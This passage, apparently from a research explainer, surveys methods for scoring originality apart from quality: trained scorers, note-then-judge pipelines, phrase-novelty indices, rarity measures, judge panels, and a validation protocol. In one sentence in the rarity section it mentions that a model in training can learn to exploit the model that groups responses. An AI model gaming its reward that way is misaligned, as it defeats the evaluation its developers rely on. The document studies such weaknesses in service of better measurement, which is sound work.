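Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the halo effect, but some confusion between criteria remains. Several other methods change what the scorer learns from or what it sees.

### Training a scorer on one kind of rating

A developer can train a scorer on human ratings, as with OCSAI and CLAUS, but use originality ratings for one score and quality ratings for another.

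In *Automated scoring of creative problem solving with large language models*, Luchini, Maliakkal and colleagues (2025) used a task that describes an everyday dilemma, such as a coworker's roommate causing trouble that puts two jobs at risk, and asks for a creative solution. Their scorer, CPS-AI, gives separate scores for originality and effectiveness, both on a scale from −2 to 2, according to the Creativity Assessment Platform's *Assessment of Creative Problem Solving*.

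Such a scorer seems to be much more accurate on problems that were in its training data. *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024) describes an originality scorer for the same task, apparently an early version of this one. Its predictions correlated with experts' originality ratings at 0.41 on problems that were not in its training data. But *CAP* (Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues, 2025) lists the problem-solving scorer among those with correlations above 0.8. The higher figure probably comes from new answers to problems that were in the training data. If so, a developer with new problems would need new human ratings.

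Scorers of this kind also work on very short stories. *Automated assessment of creativity in multilingual narratives* reports correlations of at least 0.72 with human originality ratings in 11 languages. Tutone and colleagues found much lower agreement on stories for a prompted judge, though they used different stories and raters.

Like OCSAI and CLAUS, these scorers can learn the raters' habits, such as a preference for longer answers. Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues note that longer solutions typically get higher originality scores, and that language models' solutions are much longer on average than people's. Length could therefore inflate the machine scores in studies such as *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), which used CPS-AI to score 2,036 human and machine answers to one problem. Cutting the answers to their core ideas, as Domanti and colleagues did,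 would help show how much of any machine advantage comes from length.

Spelling seems to matter too. Geniblazo and Laverghetta (2026), in *An Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models*, estimated how much each word raised or lowered the scores from four trained scorers, including the problem-solving one. Words with unusual meanings for the context tended to raise scores more, which is reasonable for a measure of originality. But correctly spelled words also contributed more than misspelled ones in all four scorers, even though spelling has nothing to do with how new an idea is. The analysis shows only associations and did not control for length.

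CPS-AI's originality and quality scores may still overlap, so anyone who uses it should compare the correlation between these scores with the correlation between human ratings of originality and quality for the same answers.

### Writing notes before scoring

Another approach hides the response from the model that scores it. In CreaEval, the system introduced in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the response and writes short notes on how it does on each criterion. A second model then scores the response from the notes and the rubric, so elegant prose can affect the score only if it affects the notes.

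The main test used a six-step exercise based on a long-running school competition. Each response addresses a future scenario, such as plastic pollution around Hawaii in 2035. It contains a list of up to eight challenges, the one chosen to work on, up to eight proposed solutions and an action plan. Two people scored 200 responses, with a reliability of 0.84.

The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The figures for direct scoring and CreaEval are averages over four judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus). The trained model is small and learned from 70% of the human scores.

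| What was scored | Direct scoring | Trained model | CreaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step task, all criteria | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Six-step task, originality of challenges | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Six-step task, originality of solutions | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Alternate Uses Task, originality | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Stories, originality | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Part of the improvement comes from less lenient scoring. When the judges scored solutions directly, their originality scores clustered near the top of the scale, while CreaEval's were spread more like people's. This kappa falls when a judge is too generous, but an ordinary correlation does not, so comparing the two roughly shows how much leniency mattered. CreaEval's lead over direct scoring is 0.31 by kappa and 0.20 by correlation for the originality of challenges, and 0.38 and 0.34 for the originality of solutions. So the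 notes also helped the judges rank the responses, which a simple correction for generosity would not have done.

The notes seem to account for most of CreaEval's improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model to score from notes instead of full responses, its average agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.63, almost as high as CreaEval's. But the notes have to be good. When the note-writer covered all six steps in one pass, some of its notes were only "yes" or "no", and agreement fell to 0.01.

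CreaEval's four judges also gave more similar scores than judges who read the responses directly, partly because all four read the same notes from one model. The judges never disagreed on the number of different categories among the challenges, since the notes already named the categories and the judges only had to count them. If the note-writing model wrongly labels a common idea as rare, all four judges will probably repeat the mistake. Average agreement with people stayed above 0.6 when other models wrote the notes, so the method doesn't depend on one particular note-writer. A developer could still test how stable a score is by having a different model write the notes for each judge.

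These results show that CreaEval's originality scores are closer to people's, but not that they are separate from its other scores. The note-writer covers every criterion for a step in one call, and the judge then scores all criteria in one call, so one score can still influence another. Wang and colleagues report agreement with people on each criterion, but not the correlations between criteria.

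The task's originality score also depends on the number of ideas, because it adds up 0, 1 or 2 points for each idea, to a maximum of 16. Eight mildly original ideas and four highly original ones both total 8, so a judge can match people's totals partly by counting the valid ideas. Dividing the total by the number of ideas would remove this dependence.

There is only slight evidence that notes reduce the effect of length. The correlation between the length of the action plan and its score for detail was 5.8% lower with CreaEval than with direct scoring, and longer plans usually contain more detail. Wang and colleagues did not run the same check on originality. CreaEval is also slower, taking a median of 173 seconds per response compared with 30 for direct scoring, and it uses about three times as many tokens.

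### Counting new phrases

A computer can measure one kind of novelty without any judge, by searching a large body of text for phrases that match the response. The Creativity Index does this with web text. It starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness:

L-uniqueness = words that are in no matching phrase of L or more words / all words in the response

The index combines results for a range of phrase lengths, L. A response made of stock phrases scores low, and one with no long matches scores high.

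Take two made-up answers to the brick task, each ten words long:

- "Grind the brick into powder and use it as paint."
- "Stack bricks with mortar until they enclose your vegetable patch."

If L is 5 and the only match on the web is "and use it as paint", five of the first answer's ten words are in a matching phrase, so its L-uniqueness is 0.5. The second answer has no match and scores 1.0 because its wording is newer, even though its idea, a garden wall, is older. Lu and colleagues accordingly treat the Creativity Index as a measure of creativity at the level of phrases.

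High scores are also easy to get with nonsense, since a random string of words matches nothing. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, deal with this by combining phrase novelty with a quality score. They take originality as the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n words) that never appear in the training data of the model that wrote it. GPT-4o rates quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the two numbers go into a harmonic mean:

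novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

A random string has an originality of 1 and a quality of 0, so its novelty is 0. But the formula doesn't help with the brick answers. Each contains six five-word runs, and one of the paint answer's runs is a match, so the originality scores are 0.83 for the paint answer and 1.0 for the wall answer. If both have a quality of 0.9, their novelty scores are 0.87 and 0.95, so the wall answer still scores higher.

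The originality half of this measure is free of halo, because a phrase search has no general impression of the text. A developer loses that advantage by looking only at the combined number. Padmakumar and colleagues' results for OLMo, a family of open models, on problems that call for an inventive use of everyday objects show how:

| Model | Originality (six-word runs) | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
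| OLMo-1B | 0.739 | 0.278 | 0.362 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.747 | 0.458 | 0.517 |

Novelty rose by 43%, almost entirely because quality improved, while the originality of the phrases hardly changed. The quality half of the novelty score also depends on a model judge, whose scores had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 with human ratings across the study's three tasks.

Phrase counts depend on the phrase length and comparison text chosen, as well as on the response. In the same set of short stories by the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, 17% of four-word runs were new, compared with 42% of five-word runs and 68% of six-word runs. Padmakumar and colleagues found that further training made OLMo's phrases more original, whereas earlier researchers using the Creativity Index found that training on human feedback made models' phrases less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because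 they searched the models' own training data, while the earlier researchers searched general web text.

When researchers have compared wording-based measures with human ratings, the two have tended to agree only loosely. In the studies of semantic-distance tools that Patterson and colleagues review, the tools' scores correlated with human creativity ratings of single responses at about 0.12 to 0.40, while trained scorers often exceed 0.70. Although a phrase search is a good test for copying, it is therefore a poor substitute for an originality rating.

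### Comparing a response with other responses

Whether a use for a brick is uncommon depends on what everyone else suggests. A direct measure of this needs a set of responses to the same prompt:

rarity = 1 − (responses with the same idea / all responses)

If 50 of 200 people suggest a garden wall and two suggest pigment, the wall has a rarity of 0.75 and the pigment 0.99.

A judge that sees only one response has to guess these shares. It may guess well for the brick task, because much has been written about it. It has much less information about a new prompt, or about responses that all come from one model. For example, a single story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may look original, but a judge that saw 100 stories from the same model would have evidence that Elias is a cliché.

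Reference texts appear to help judges rate originality. In Wang and colleagues' tests on stories, a judge given human-written stories for comparison reached an agreement of 0.58 with people on originality, compared with 0.25 for direct scoring. CreaEval reached 0.62, which was not significantly better than the method with reference stories.

Scoring originality by rarity requires a large set of responses. If 5% of people would suggest a certain idea, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a set of 20 will mention it, and it will then look unique. With 100 responses, the chance falls below 1%. People or another model usually decide which responses contain the same idea, because matching words would separate "garden wall" from "barrier around the vegetables". A model that groups the responses has some of the same problems as a model judge, and a model in training can learn to exploit it, as in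 Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Rarity also needs a quality score beside it, because a nonsensical use for a brick, such as eating it for breakfast, would get full marks for rarity.

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 17 language models separately on quality, novelty and diversity across eight tasks, which range from thinking of uses for objects to writing stories and computer programs. Quality is how well a response does the task, novelty is how far it departs from ordinary responses, and diversity is how much a model's responses differ from one another. Novelty and diversity need separate scores because a model can produce many different responses that are all ordinary, or keep producing the same unusual one.

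Of the three, only novelty always has to be judged against something other than the model's own output. Hou and colleagues compare stories with existing human writing, programs with known human solutions, and uses for objects with common associations. The resulting measures don't agree well. Across the models, the measures of surprise in stories and unconventional solutions in programming correlated at −0.25. Calling a model "more original" therefore means little unless the developer also says what its output was compared with.

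An average score can hide differences in novelty. OLMo2-7B scores higher overall than Mistral-7B (0.462 against 0.423) but lower on novelty (0.340 against 0.393). A developer looking for unusual ideas might therefore prefer Mistral-7B despite its lower overall score.

Quality and novelty scores can be reported separately and still be correlated. The published averages for the 17 models correlate at 0.88, mostly because stronger models score higher on both. Among the nine models with the lowest quality scores, the correlation is −0.45, though nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Neither figure shows whether the scores would distinguish an original response from a good one when both come from the same model. Testing that requires comparing individual responses to the same prompt.

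### Panels of judges and instructions to ignore length

A panel averages the scores of several judges, which cancels errors that differ between them but not errors they share. If the judges' errors are equally large:

error variance of the average = shared error variance + individual error variance / number of judges

Suppose a single judge's error variance is 1.0, half of it shared with the other judges and half independent. Averaging the scores of four such judges reduces the variance to 0.625, but adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5.

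Hou and colleagues suggest using panels to reduce the biases of individual judges, but they did not test the kind of panel they recommend. Voting and debate made little difference to the originality scores in Modarres and colleagues' study.

Developers can also tell every judge on a panel to ignore length. This takes almost no effort, but developers can't tell from the panel's scores whether the judges followed the instruction. Instructions to keep criteria apart helped little in Hu, Gao and colleagues' tests and did not prevent the high correlations that Feuer and colleagues found.

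A developer can test the instruction by having the panel score a short and a padded version of the same ideas, with and without the instruction. If padding raises the average originality score by 0.6 points without the instruction and by 0.2 with it, the instruction has removed two-thirds of the effect. The test should also include longer versions that add a real idea, because a judge that marks down every long answer would otherwise pass.

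### Checking the scores before using them

Anyone who collects both scores can check them with a fairly small study:

1. **Choose the texts.** Take about 240 responses from the source that the judge will score in practice, and make sure that they include both clichés and real surprises. This number gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.18, the value in the earlier made-up example. If many of the responses answer the same few prompts, the study needs more.
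2. **Collect human ratings of both criteria.** Have at least three people rate each text for originality and three others rate it for quality, so that one person's general impression can't affect both. Show the originality raters other responses to the same prompt. Report how well the raters agree on each criterion.
3. **Score each criterion in its own call.** Run the judge at least twice with the original rubric and once with a reworded one, to see how much the scores depend on chance and phrasing.
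4. **Rewrite some of the texts.** For about 50 of them, replace the idea with a common one while keeping the length and polish the same. Then make a second version that keeps the original idea but adds words without adding content. Ask people to confirm that each rewrite changed only what it should. The originality score should fall for the first version and stay about the same for the second.
5. **Report the partial correlation.** Give the spread of the originality scores, their correlation with human originality ratings, and the same correlation with the judge's quality score held fixed, with its 95% interval.

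Hou and colleagues used a further check that suits the second step. It leaves out one human rater at a time and tests whether the judge is closer to the remaining raters than that person was. The judge passes if it is closer for more than half of the raters. A judge that passes could stand in for one of these people, which is a weak standard if they barely agree. Passing also doesn't show whether the judge separates originality from quality. A judge that gave each text identical scores for the two could pass on both if the human ratings of originality and quality were similar enough.

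If the interval around the partial correlation includes zero, the study has found no clear evidence that the originality score adds information beyond the quality score. The developer should improve the originality score or leave it out of the reward. If the partial correlation is clearly positive but padding also raises the originality score, the judge is responding to both the idea and the length of the response, and the developer should compare only responses of similar length.
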